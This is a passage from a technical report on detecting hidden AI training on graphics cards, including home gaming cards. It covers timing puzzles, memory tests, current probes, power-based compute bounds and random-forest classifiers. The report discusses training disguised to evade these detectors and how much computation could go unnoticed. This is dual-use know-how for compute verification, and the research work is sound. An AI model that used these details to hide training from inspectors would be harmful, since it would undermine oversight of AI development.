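A hundred puzzles give an average accurate to about 10%, and detecting a 5% slowdown would take well over a thousand puzzles. The chained calculations have much steadier timing but mostly test the general-purpose units rather than the matrix-multiplication units.

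In all these experiments, the competing job was a trained language model answering prompts. The delays therefore show that the card is busy, not that it is training. A demanding game would probably cause delays too, and the puzzles would slow the game.

Their other test checks what is in the card's memory. The verifier first fills a large part of the memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that depends on scattered pieces of it. If the owner has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the card has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly

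ΔT ≈ S/B,

where S is the amount of data the card has to fetch and B is the speed of the connection. With 60 GB of random data on an H100, moving it off the card added more than 350 milliseconds, a gap large enough to notice over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit beside the random data and pushed some of it out, which also produced a visible delay.

Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead over ten minutes. Continuously running the puzzles raised power consumption, used memory and slowed the language model. The memory test needed almost no extra power and hardly affected speed, but it has to keep most of the card's memory occupied. They did not work out alarm thresholds or rates of missed and false detections.

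That memory requirement makes the test impractical for a home computer. The 60 GB block filled three quarters of the H100's memory. The same share of an RTX 4090 would be 18 GB, leaving only 6 GB for games and other programs. That is still enough to train a small model. Filling more of the memory would prevent such training but make the card useless to its owner. The test is better suited to hardware that is supposed to be idle, such as data-centre chips that an agreement has taken out of service.

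### A probe on the power cable

An inspector's own probe avoids forged telemetry because its readings never pass through the owner's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp had already built a classifier to recognise training from an H200's current. Kimpson instead trained a model only on permitted work, so that it would flag everything else.

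The permitted work consisted of a language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the chip standing idle. The detector calculated 25 features from each five-second window of current. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 training sessions hidden among permitted work, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. The false-alarm rate during real use is therefore quite uncertain.

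The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When these were made in about four minutes on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would need to record over several sessions. Some mistakes are also hard to notice. In one trial, Kimpson set the alarm threshold using idle periods that the model had not learned from. The threshold rose so high that the detector missed all 188 hidden sessions, and it gave no false alarms that might have revealed the fault. Reference recordings that contained AI training could have the same effect. Kimpson advises inspectors to test the detector with known examples of training, including some that closely resemble permitted work.

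An alarm means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. When the H200 ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. That is correct under an agreement in which operators list everything they run. In a home, however, every new game or video editor would set off the alarm until someone recorded it, and the owner would have to tell the inspector about every program in advance.

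A classifier trained on examples of both training and other work suits home use better, because it can ignore unfamiliar games. Kimpson tested one for comparison. It raised no alarms on work unrelated to AI, but it raised three false alarms in under half an hour of text generation. Kimpson also tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled all prompt reading as training, while the other made few such errors but missed one of the disguised runs entirely. These errors occurred even though both classifiers had been developed on the same type of chip, so a classifier that works in one laboratory may need new recordings before anyone can rely on it elsewhere.

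Kimpson's probe did not measure the power that a graphics card draws through the motherboard slot. Someone would also have to open the computer, fit the probe and make sure it stayed in place. This could suit a volunteer who wants to prove compliance, but it is hard to imagine on millions of home computers.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

A power meter could also help to estimate how much computation took place, which matters for rules that limit training compute. Kimpson and colleagues tested how well this works on A100s. They describe the power draw as

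P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses and P₀ is the power the chip needs for everything else. The difficulty is that r varies widely. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this range came from the precision of the numbers, which alone changed the cost by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two. The same electricity can therefore pay for very different amounts of work.

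They then calculated β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading can't rule out. A β of 1 means as much work as the chip could do in the whole period at its top speed for the declared number format. The result depends on h, the share of this capacity that the declared work uses:

β(h) = min[h(r₁ − r₀)/q + ΔP₀/(qF₀), (1 − h)γ].

Here r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, q is the least energy a hidden operation can use, ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the chip's other power use, and F₀ is the chip's top speed in the declared format. The hidden work may use a format that runs γ times as fast. The expression before the comma is the limit set by energy, and the one after it is the limit set by the time left on the chip.

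For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, at least 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, and an uncertainty of 41.2 watts in other power use. The chip's top speed in the declared format is 312 trillion operations a second, and γ is 2. The energy limit is then about 2.14h + 0.26, and the time limit is 2(1 − h). They meet when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, which gives β = 1.16.

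This is a cautious upper bound, because it combines several worst cases that might never occur together. In actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy the same as in an honest run. The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors can repeat the declared work on similar hardware and know the original chip's clock speed, but no method of checking that speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower the bound to 0.059.

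A home has none of these advantages, because nobody declares what a gaming computer is going to do or reruns the work to check. Kimpson and colleagues also used the A100's own energy counter, whereas a plug-in meter would include energy used by the processor and fans and lost in the power supply, which adds uncertainty.

A meter could still rule out very large runs. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, an A100 would need at least 1,400 kilowatt-hours to perform 10^22 operations, the lowest threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An average American household uses roughly that much in a month and a half, and the electricity company's meter would record it whatever software the owner installed. Fine-tuning uses far too little electricity to stand out. The earlier example of 10 million tokens on an RTX 4090 uses about 0.45 kilowatt-hours at the card's full power, no more than an hour of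 a demanding game.

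## How training differs from games, rendering and scientific computing

A small fine-tuning run can use as little electricity as an hour of gaming, so a detector has to measure the pattern of the graphics card's work as well as the amount. Training has several recognisable features, but each also appears in some other kind of work.

### Number formats

AI models tolerate rounding, so training and inference mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Modern graphics cards multiply small matrices of these numbers in special circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. Monfared and colleagues cite studies in which matrix multiplication made up over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, and these circuits do nearly all of it. A game's ordinary shading, which computes each pixel's colour, uses 32-bit numbers on the card's general-purpose units. Scientific simulations often need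 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps.

The RTX 5090's speed differs greatly between these formats, according to the specification that NVIDIA publishes:

| Arithmetic on an RTX 5090 | Trillion FLOP per second | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, matrix units | 419 | Inference, some training |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 209.5 | Training and inference |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 104.8 | Shading, rendering, many simulations |
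| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 1.6 | High-precision simulation |

Heavy use of 64-bit arithmetic would be good evidence that a card is not training. It is probably rare on gaming cards, though, because anyone who needs that precision has a strong reason to buy other hardware. Simulations run at home are more likely to use 32-bit arithmetic, which makes them look like graphics.

A monitoring tool from Harvard's Kempner Institute, an AI research centre, already sorts GPUs this way. According to the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the tool normally labels work scientific if the 64-bit units are active at least 20% of the time and the card's processors at least half the time. It labels work "DL training or large-scale inference" if the matrix units are active at least half the time and the processors at least 60%. The tool does not try to separate training from inference,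 and number formats give it little basis for doing so.

To use this clue, a detector also has to measure which units inside the card are busy. The nine NVML signals that Rahman and Tajdari read don't show this. Performance counters do, but they are harder to access on a home computer.

### Calculations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. It determines whether a card spends its time calculating or waiting for data, so it might seem useful for recognising training.

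Take a layer that turns K input values into M output values for each token, with everything in 16 bits. Processing B tokens requires 2BKM operations, and the weights (the layer's parameters) occupy 2KM bytes. That comes to B operations per byte of weights. Counting the inputs and outputs as well gives

I = 2BKM / 2(KM + BK + BM).

For a layer with K = M = 4,096 and a batch of 2,048 tokens, the intensity I is 1,024. The backward pass has two multiplications with matrices of the same three sizes, so each also has an intensity of 1,024. Reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens has the same intensity too, because it is the same calculation as the forward pass.

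| Task | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|
| Training, forward pass, 2,048 tokens | 1,024 |
| Training, each multiplication of the backward pass | 1,024 |
| Inference, reading a 2,048-token prompt | 1,024 |
| Inference, generating one token at a time | 1 |
| Training, optimizer update with Adam | About 0.6 |

The last figure assumes about 14 operations and 22 bytes of memory traffic per parameter. The traffic comes from the card reading the parameter, its gradient and two running averages, then writing back all but the gradient.

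These numbers should be compared with the card's ratio of computing speed to memory speed. The RTX 5090 can do 209.5 trillion operations and move 1.792 trillion bytes a second, a ratio of 117 FLOP per byte. (The ratio doubles to 234 if the card also adds up the products in 16 bits, which is faster but less accurate.) Training and prompt reading are far above this ratio, so they keep the arithmetic units busy. Generating text and the optimizer update are far below it, so they leave the arithmetic units idle while data moves to and from memory.

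*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on an H100 NVL, a data-centre card whose ratio is 214. The main matrix multiplications in ordinary language models ran the card's processors at 73–97% of their top throughput while it processed new prompts, but at only 6.5–12.7% while it generated text. Prompt processing doesn't always resemble training, however. In the smallest test, utilization was only 8–11% when the software had already processed almost the whole prompt and stored the results.

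A private chatbot is one of the easier workloads to tell apart from training because its arithmetic intensity usually stays near 1. A company can raise the intensity of text generation by answering many people at once, since the card then reads each weight once for the whole group. Someone chatting with a model at home usually has no one to share the card with. NVML's utilization reading may not show the difference in intensity, because it measures the share of time in which the card was running any kernel. It can be close to 100% for both training and text generation.

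Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. They ran 286 set-ups that were not training on an H100 NVL and compared them with a range of real training runs. Of these, 101 (35.3%) fell inside training's range. The set-ups comprised:

- 115 in which language models read prompts. With 32-bit numbers, their intensity matched training almost exactly.
- 95 in which older image-recognition networks classified pictures. These entered the training range as the number of pictures per batch grew.
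- 30 in which language models generated text, which remained limited by memory.
- 19 with vision transformers, a newer kind of image model. These reached the training range with a single picture.
- 18 with models in different number formats.
- 9 that ran only the forward pass of a training program.

Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for difficult cases, and a different selection would have given a different percentage, so the 35.3% can't be used as a false-alarm rate for home computers. All 286 set-ups were neural networks, with no games or simulations among them. But the result rules out a simple threshold, and this should hold on gaming cards too, since arithmetic intensity depends mostly on the program.

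How long the high intensity lasts is more informative. At its theoretical peak, an RTX 5090 would process a 2,048-token prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model in about 0.14 seconds. Generating a 500-token answer would then take at least four seconds, because the card must read all 14 GB of weights for every token. A chat therefore consists of short bursts of intense calculation followed by longer stretches limited by memory bandwidth. Training sustains intense calculation for minutes or days, with brief interruptions for updates. Some inference is just as steady, such as summarising thousands of documents or generating images all night, so duration alone can't distinguish it from training.

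### Power levels

Heavy computation uses a lot of power, whatever its purpose. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 programs from AI, physical simulation and network analysis to help computing centres manage electricity, not to detect training. They measured power every one or two milliseconds on an AMD MI300X, a data-centre chip, and recorded how often the power reached each level. They then grouped programs with similar distributions.

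The groups mixed programs with different purposes. One group, in which power often exceeded the chip's rated limit, combined image generation and language-model inference with LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, and LULESH, which simulates shock waves. Training the language model LLaMA2-7B fell into a middle group, alongside a program that predicts how proteins fold. When Jain and colleagues later added a language model that was new to the system, its closest match was MILC, a particle-physics simulation, and the two distributions were almost identical.

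The same program could also change groups when its input changed. Training the image-recognition network ResNet50 fell into the high-power group with one dataset and into the middle group with another. MILC moved from the low-power group to the middle one when it simulated a larger grid. A detector that had learned the typical power level of "training" or "simulation" would have trouble with such changes.

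Jain and colleagues sorted the programs separately by how heavily they used the processors and memory of an NVIDIA A100. They classed LLaMA2-7B training as memory-intensive, along with programs that search large networks for the shortest path. This is surprising because training is compute-intensive in theory. They had to shorten or shrink this run because of time limits on the cluster, which may have affected the result. The result still suggests that an average over a whole training run can hide the matrix multiplications that make up most of its arithmetic.

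Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic about power, arguing that energy is the hardest clue to suppress because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same number of tokens. But an outside observer doesn't know how many tokens the card has processed, so an energy total has the same weakness as an operation count.

A distribution of power levels doesn't show their order, which can distinguish programs that otherwise look alike. Jain and colleagues found that LSMS, which simulates the electrons in materials, had power peaks as high as those of language-model inference, but they came in occasional bursts. Between bursts, the chip was nearly idle while the computer's main processor did other work, and each cycle took tens of seconds. A language model answering prompts had a cycle of about three seconds, with roughly one second of intense prompt processing followed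 by two seconds of text generation at lower power.

### The repeating step

Training repeats a distinctive cycle in which every batch ends with an optimizer update, a step that inference lacks. During the update, the arithmetic units stall on memory access.

By a rough calculation, an RTX 5090 training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 tokens per step could repeat this cycle around nine times a second. Ordinary training with Adam needs at least 18 GB for a model of this size, which leaves room on the card for activations. At peak speed, the forward and backward passes take 88 milliseconds. The update moves about 33 GB of data, which takes 18 milliseconds, or 17% of the step. With a batch 16 times larger, a step would take about 1.4 seconds and the update would account for just over 1% of it.

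NVML can't capture a cycle that fast, because readings taken once a second can't resolve a pattern that repeats more often than every two seconds. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can therefore detect individual steps only when they are long, and otherwise has to rely on slower patterns. It compares readings up to 20 seconds apart and checks for regular cycles in power, such as those from repeated passes through a dataset. A short fine-tuning run might not last long enough to produce many of these cycles.

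An external probe can record much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million current readings a second on their H200 and found that the forward pass, backward pass and update differed most clearly in fluctuations slower than 200 a second. In principle, a much cheaper instrument could detect such slow changes. They tested this by discarding most of their readings, and at 38,000 a second their classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. They didn't test lower rates, so it is still unclear whether a few hundred readings a second would be enough.

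Their comparison with inference was demanding. In every inference recording, a model was reading prompts at the same batch size as in training, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the low intensity of text generation. The comparison with other software was easier, because the 25 kinds of non-AI work they recorded didn't include a complete game, renderer or simulation. Each was either an idle card or a single operation repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or multiplying 16-bit matrices.

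Games and scientific simulations also run in cycles. A game draws a new frame perhaps 60 times a second, and a physics simulation repeats the same calculations for every step of simulated time. Many of these cycles also alternate between arithmetic and memory traffic. *Architectural Classification of XR Workloads* (Shi, Yang and Catthoor, 2026) profiled 12 programs used in virtual and augmented reality on a Quadro T2000, a small graphics chip for laptops. One program, NeRF, uses a neural network to draw a three-dimensional scene. It switched repeatedly between running the network, which used the arithmetic units heavily, and collecting sample points, which used memory heavily. On average, its arithmetic units were only moderately busy, as in most of the 12 programs.

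A repeating pattern is therefore weak evidence of training, even when it includes a memory-limited phase. Stronger evidence would be a long stretch of matrix multiplication followed by an update whose duration matches the size of the model and is the same at every step. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that a fast probe could recognise this sequence on a data-centre chip. No comparable recordings from a gaming card appear to exist. LoRA makes the update much shorter, so the sequence is harder to see.

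### Memory that rises and levels off

Memory use climbs during the first steps of training and then levels off, because each later step reuses the same space. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier measures how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to settle. A monitor that starts halfway through a run would miss the rise.

Much other software also keeps its memory use steady. A simulation typically sets aside memory for its grid or particles at the start and keeps it until the end. Programs that serve language models commonly reserve most of the card's memory at launch to leave room for long conversations. Games may be easier to distinguish from training because they load and discard textures as the player moves around, but a game's memory use could stay flat for a long time if the player stays in one place.

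Memory use is also ambiguous. An RTX 5090 with 30 of its 32 GB occupied could be training a model with a little over two billion parameters or running one with close to 15 billion. An observer who knew which model was on the card could tell these cases apart, but NVML reports only the total memory in use.

Memory use is more useful for ruling out training than for identifying it. A card with 3 GB in use can't be training all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model unless most of the weights, gradients and optimizer state are stored elsewhere, and moving them to and from the card produces traffic that can also be detected.

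### Traffic between cards

When several cards train one model together, they have to combine their results. In the simplest arrangement, each card holds a full copy of the model and works on different text, and the cards average their gradients before every update. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has about 3 GB of gradients per update. Larger models are often split so that each card stores only a share of the parameters. Each card then collects the missing parameters from the others before it needs them. After the backward pass, the cards add up their gradients, and each card receives the totals for its own share.

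Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise this exchange in training runs for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they consider training on several cards harder to hide than training on one. They attribute this to traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between data-centre chips, but none of their nine signals measures it. They recorded traffic only on PCIe, the card's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer. The classifier presumably detected the exchange indirectly, through its effect on power or utilization.

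Recent gaming cards have no NVLink and send everything over PCIe, so NVML would directly measure the traffic between them during training. A detector would still have to distinguish this traffic from that of other workloads. For example, cards that share a simulation swap data about the edges of their regions after every time step, and cards that run one large model together pass intermediate results to each other throughout.

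Most home computers have only one graphics card, so there is no traffic between cards to detect. But training can still produce heavy traffic between the card and main memory if the model is too big for the card and the program keeps most of the model in main memory, as LLMQ does. Inference on an oversized model also loads parameters onto the card, but it doesn't send gradients or updated parameters back. Games also mostly load data onto the card. NVML reports traffic in each direction separately, so steady traffic both ways could be a useful sign of training. This is inferred from how the programs work and would need testing on real ones.

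(Cards in different homes can also train one model together over the internet, which puts the exchange on the network connection.)

### Neural networks inside games

Games were once fairly easy to distinguish from AI by their number formats, but they now run neural networks themselves. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 50 Series* page describes the current version of DLSS, a set of features that many games use. The game draws its frames at low resolution, and a neural network turns them into sharper, larger images. Another network can generate up to five more frames for each one the game draws, so AI can produce five of every six frames on the screen. These networks run on the same matrix units as training. NVIDIA has also developed networks that decompress textures and make faces look more natural.

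All of this is inference, and it comes in short bursts between other graphics work. A card running such a game would probably show lower and less steady matrix-unit activity than one training a language model, but there is little published evidence on how well a detector can distinguish them. Rahman and Tajdari's non-AI runs included 65 of scientific software, 36 of rendering or video processing and 36 of cryptocurrency mining. They list no games, although gaming is the most obvious heavy use of a gaming card.

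At least one graphics technique also trains a neural network while someone plays a game. *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing* (Müller, Rousselle and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at NVIDIA to compute realistic lighting faster. Following every ray of light through many reflections takes too long for a game, so the program follows most rays for only a short distance and uses a small network to estimate the rest. Because the lighting changes whenever a lamp or an object moves, the program keeps training the network on a small sample of longer rays.

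This is full training, with a forward pass, a backward pass and an Adam update, and the network runs on the matrix units in 16-bit numbers. The program performs four updates per frame, each using 16,384 examples. At 60 frames a second, that makes 240 updates and almost four million examples every second. On an RTX 3090, training and using the network took about 2.6 of the 16.6 milliseconds available per frame at a resolution of 1920 × 1080. An untrained network became good enough to use after about eight frames.

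The network is tiny, though, with seven layers that are mostly 64 neurons wide, or roughly 25,000 parameters. By the 6ND rule, training it takes about 10 billion FLOP per frame, or 0.6 trillion per second, which is less than 1% of what the RTX 3090's matrix units can do. Running the network to light the scene takes around ten times as much arithmetic as training it. The parameters and Adam's running averages would fit many times over in the card's 6 MB of on-chip cache, so the update needs little access to the main graphics memory. Müller and colleagues found that Adam added practically no time.

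A detector that relies on power or memory readings would therefore probably miss this training. One that searched driver calls for a backward pass might well find it, and would be correct to report that the card was training a model. The player would need about 200 hours in the game to match the computation in the earlier example of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. Anyone who wants to exclude such games has to set a minimum size for the training that counts.

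## Building and testing a classifier on consumer graphics cards

Number formats, power levels, memory use and repeating cycles are each weak evidence of training, so a detector has to combine them. Researchers usually do this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings which combinations of readings indicate which kind of work. They run known programs, record the readings, fit the classifier to some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

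Only one published study appears to have built and tested a classifier for detecting AI training on consumer graphics cards. In work presented at a 2026 machine-learning workshop, Rahman and Tajdari tested nine types of NVIDIA card, including three consumer cards. *TEXAS* (Motta, 2026) also used consumer cards (the RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070), but its classifier sorts jobs by type of AI model, with cryptocurrency mining as another category, and needs retraining for each card.

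### The MIT Supercloud challenge

An earlier benchmark used similar readings from data-centre chips. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released labelled recordings from a computing cluster at MIT and invited other researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. The data came from 3,430 jobs on NVIDIA V100s. Many jobs used several GPUs, so there were more than 17,000 separate recordings. Each sample lasted about a minute and contained nine readings a second from seven sensors, which covered power, temperature, memory and utilization.

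A random forest gave the best result, 93.02%. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the data, such as whether power exceeded a certain level. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the recordings, and combining their answers evens out the mistakes of single trees.

Tang and colleagues reduced the 3,780 numbers in each sample to 28 before giving them to the forest. These 28 describe how much each sensor's readings varied and how closely each pair of sensors rose and fell together. This worked best on a minute from the middle of a job. On the first minute, no method did better than 83.17%, possibly because programs spend that time loading data, which looks similar whatever the network.

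All the labelled jobs in the challenge were AI training, so it showed that such readings can distinguish one training job from another, but not that they can distinguish training from anything else. Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as evidence that the readings can distinguish AI work from other computing, but its labelled data couldn't test that.

### The recordings

Rahman and Tajdari collected their own data on training and many other kinds of work. They made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, and read the nine NVML signals once a second.

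| Kind of work | Runs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | 180 of supervised training, such as image recognition and small language models; 224 of training with methods for several GPUs; 42 of LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 of language models; 49 of image classification; 39 of other models, such as speech recognition and image generation |
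| Not AI | 185 | 65 of scientific software; 36 of cryptocurrency mining; 36 of rendering or video processing; 34 of an idle card; 14 others |

The consumer cards were an RTX 4050 in a laptop, an RTX 5080 in a desktop and an RTX 5090 in the cloud. A home computer's card usually also runs the display and plays videos while it does other work, but a card in a cloud server probably doesn't.

The runs averaged just under three minutes each, for a total of about 65 hours. Many of the readings must therefore come from the first minutes of a program, when the card is still warming up. A monitor on a home computer would often observe programs that had been running for an hour or more. The published results don't show whether the classifier remains accurate for that long.

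### From readings to features

The classifier works on features, which are numbers that summarize the readings. Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into overlapping windows and calculated 166 features for each window. They tried several window lengths, but their main results use 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds.

Most of the features, 117 of them, are basic statistics. For each of the nine signals, they calculated 13 numbers, including the average, the highest and lowest values and several measures of spread. One of these is the coefficient of variation,

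c = σ/μ,

where σ is the standard deviation and μ the average. A desktop card that spends half its time at 200 watts and half at 300 has an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 50, so c is 0.2. A laptop card that alternates between 40 and 60 watts in the same way also has a c of 0.2, although it uses a fifth of the power.

Another 15 features measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds later. For a delay of k seconds, the usual formula is

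r(k) = Σ(xₜ − μ)(xₜ₊ₖ − μ) / Σ(xₜ − μ)²,

where xₜ is the reading at second t. If power rises and falls every ten seconds, r(10) is high and r(5) is negative. Rahman and Tajdari calculated this for utilization, power and memory use, at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

The remaining 34 features describe patterns that the researchers expected to separate training from other work. These include memory growth, regular power cycles, the share of time the card is idle, how often it switches between busy and idle, and how much power it draws for a given utilization.

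### Two forests

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses two random forests in sequence. The first detects whether the card is doing AI work. If it is, the second classifies that work as training or inference.

The forest that recognises AI work uses all the features, including absolute levels, because AI programs tend to use a lot of memory and keep power high for long periods. The forest that separates training from inference doesn't receive average, minimum or maximum levels of power, memory or clock speed, so it has to use the shape and timing of the signals.

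Rahman and Tajdari dropped absolute levels because they depend heavily on the card and the model. For example, a job using 12 GB of memory is impossible on the 6 GB laptop card and small for a B200. A forest trained on absolute levels might only be recognising the cards and models in its data. Someone hiding training could also imitate these levels fairly easily.

Gargiulo and Kulp applied the same principle more strictly in their two-stage forest, which classifies an H200's workload from its supply current. None of the forest's 30 features depends on the absolute size of the signal. The forest was still 97% accurate on language models absent from its training data, while always giving the most common answer would have been about 55% accurate.

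The forest that detects AI work might mistake a demanding game on a home computer for an AI program, because such a game can also use many gigabytes of memory and a lot of power. The other forest, which was trained only on AI programs, would then have to label the game as training or inference.

Each forest in the study has 400 trees. Each branch is limited to about a dozen randomly selected features, which keeps the trees from all relying on the same few. The forest outputs a probability that the card is training, and whoever runs the detector sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a low threshold for a regulator searching for hidden training and a higher one for a cloud provider that doesn't want to flag innocent customers. A home monitor would probably need a high threshold too.

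The choice of a random forest matters less than the features. XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.2% for the random forest. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8%. This suggests that the features are much more informative in combination. For example, high power use might indicate a different workload when memory use is steady than when it is changing.

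### Keeping the test separate

An accuracy figure means little unless the test data differ enough from the classifier's training data. Windows from the same run are nearly identical. A five-minute run gives 19 windows of 30 seconds, and each shares half its readings with the next. If a random split put neighbouring windows in both the training and test sets, a classifier could score well by recognising the run.

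Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by dividing the runs into five groups and keeping all windows of a run in the same group. They tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four. The MIT challenge may not have had this protection. A job on several GPUs produced several recordings with the same label, and Tang and colleagues say only that they fitted on 80% of the data and tested on 20%.

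Even when no run is split between the training and test data, the test can be too easy if the same program runs many times. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs came from 162 workloads, so the training data often included other runs of a workload in the test data. A stricter test holds out every run of one workload from training, then checks how well the classifier handles that unfamiliar program. Holding out every run on one card model tests the classifier on unfamiliar hardware.

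Even strict tests can be misleading if all the recordings come from the same experimental design. Kimpson made 300 recordings of an H200's current using Gargiulo and Kulp's design and fitted their type of classifier to them. Tested on whole groups of recordings left out of the fitting, it had an F1 score of 0.933 (a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect). But when Kimpson applied it to a different program, recorded on the same chip with the same probe, it flagged every window in which a language model was reading prompts. Another classifier, trained on that prompt reading, flagged 4% of the windows.

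A detector for home computers would face this problem constantly, because people keep installing new programs. The best evidence would come from testing it on programs that someone else had chosen and recorded, on computers that weren't used to build the detector.

### Results on ordinary workloads

In Rahman and Tajdari's main result, which covers all nine card models together, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows, missing about one in 90. Its false-positive rate was 3.06%, meaning it mislabelled about one in 33 windows of other work as training.

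The accuracy depends partly on how much of the test data was training. Of the windows that the classifier flagged, 97.39% were really training. This figure, called precision, is related to the other rates by

precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F],

where p is the share of windows that were training, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. Solving for p gives about 0.54, so more than half of the test windows were training. On a typical home computer the share would be far lower, which makes a false alarm much more likely to outnumber a real detection.

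Rahman and Tajdari introduce the 98.2% as a result on undisguised work, but it must include disguised runs. It covers 1,396 runs, and they made only 983 undisguised ones. Their results are easier to compare when sorted by what the classifier had not seen:

| New to the classifier | Disguised runs included? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The run, with data from all nine models | Yes | 98.2% |
| The run, with data from all nine models | No | 100% |
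| The workload | No | 97.6% on average |
| The run, with data from one model only | Not stated | 95.1–100% |
| The card model, with data from the other eight | Not stated | 99.8–100% |

The false-positive rate of 3.06% is hard to reconcile with the perfect score on undisguised runs. Every disguised run was training, so false positives can come only from ordinary inference and non-AI work, which the classifier labeled without error in the test without disguised runs. The most likely explanation is that learning from disguised runs that resemble inference made the classifier more likely to mistake real inference for training. If this is right, making a detector harder to evade also makes it flag more innocent users.

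The 97.6% figure, an average over roughly 90 undisguised workloads, is the most relevant one for unfamiliar programs. Rahman and Tajdari don't break down the errors, so the 2.4% error rate could mean that about two workloads were misclassified every time or that many were misclassified some of the time. Scattered errors would occasionally affect many users, but a monitor could reduce them by waiting for several suspicious windows in a row. Errors tied to a particular program would keep recurring for everyone who used it.

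Shortening the window hardly affected accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or more. A five-second window contains only about five readings, too few to show a cycle that takes ten seconds. The classifier must therefore get much of its accuracy from levels and quick fluctuations, which probably vary more between programs and cards than the basic training cycle does.

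### Moving to another card

The three consumer cards gave these results:

| Card | Computer | Memory | Accuracy with the card's own data | Accuracy with data from the other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | Laptop | 6 GB | 95.1% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | Cloud | 32 GB | 97.6% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | Desktop | 16 GB | 99.9% | 100% |

These figures probably exclude disguised runs, although Rahman and Tajdari don't say so. With disguised runs included, the classifier reached only 98.2% even when it had data from every card, so it is unlikely to do better on a card it has no data from.

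Training the classifier on a card's own data gave worse results than training it on data from other cards, probably because the other cards' data was more varied. A laptop card with 6 GB can run only small jobs, and it provides far fewer examples than the other eight card models together.

Two features of the tests limit what can be concluded from the perfect scores. Many of the same programs ran on several cards, so the classifier was often tested on programs that were already in its training data, only run on a different card. And when one consumer card was held out, the training data from the other eight models still included the other two consumer cards. Rahman and Tajdari report no test that left out all three, which would show whether a detector trained only on a varied set of data-centre chips works on gaming computers.

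Training on a single hardware model worked much less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was both trained and tested on data-centre chips. It was lower between different consumer cards, and between consumer cards and data-centre chips. A classifier trained on one consumer card often scored below 50% on a data-centre chip, which is worse than chance.

Decision trees are prone to this kind of failure because they can't extrapolate. A tree fitted only to data from a 6 GB card can't distinguish 10 GB of memory use from 100 GB. Both exceed anything in its data, so it treats them like the jobs that used the most memory on the small card. If most of those jobs were training, the tree may label nearly everything on a large chip as training. The transfer tests appear to have used a single forest with all the features, so they don't show how much the two-stage design would help.

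Rahman and Tajdari consider these failures irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect data from many card models. That is reasonable for data centres, which use relatively few models, but home computers are much more varied. Even the same laptop chip can have different power limits in different laptops, and the only laptop in the study had the lowest accuracy when the classifier relied on its own data. A detector would probably need recordings from many gaming cards and laptops, and new recordings whenever a new generation comes out.

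### Checking the power readings

Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug on the RTX 5080 desktop to test how closely NVML's power readings match the power drawn at the wall. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings, one pair a second, during 49 runs.

For the 13 undisguised runs, including one with the computer idle, the best straight-line fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W.

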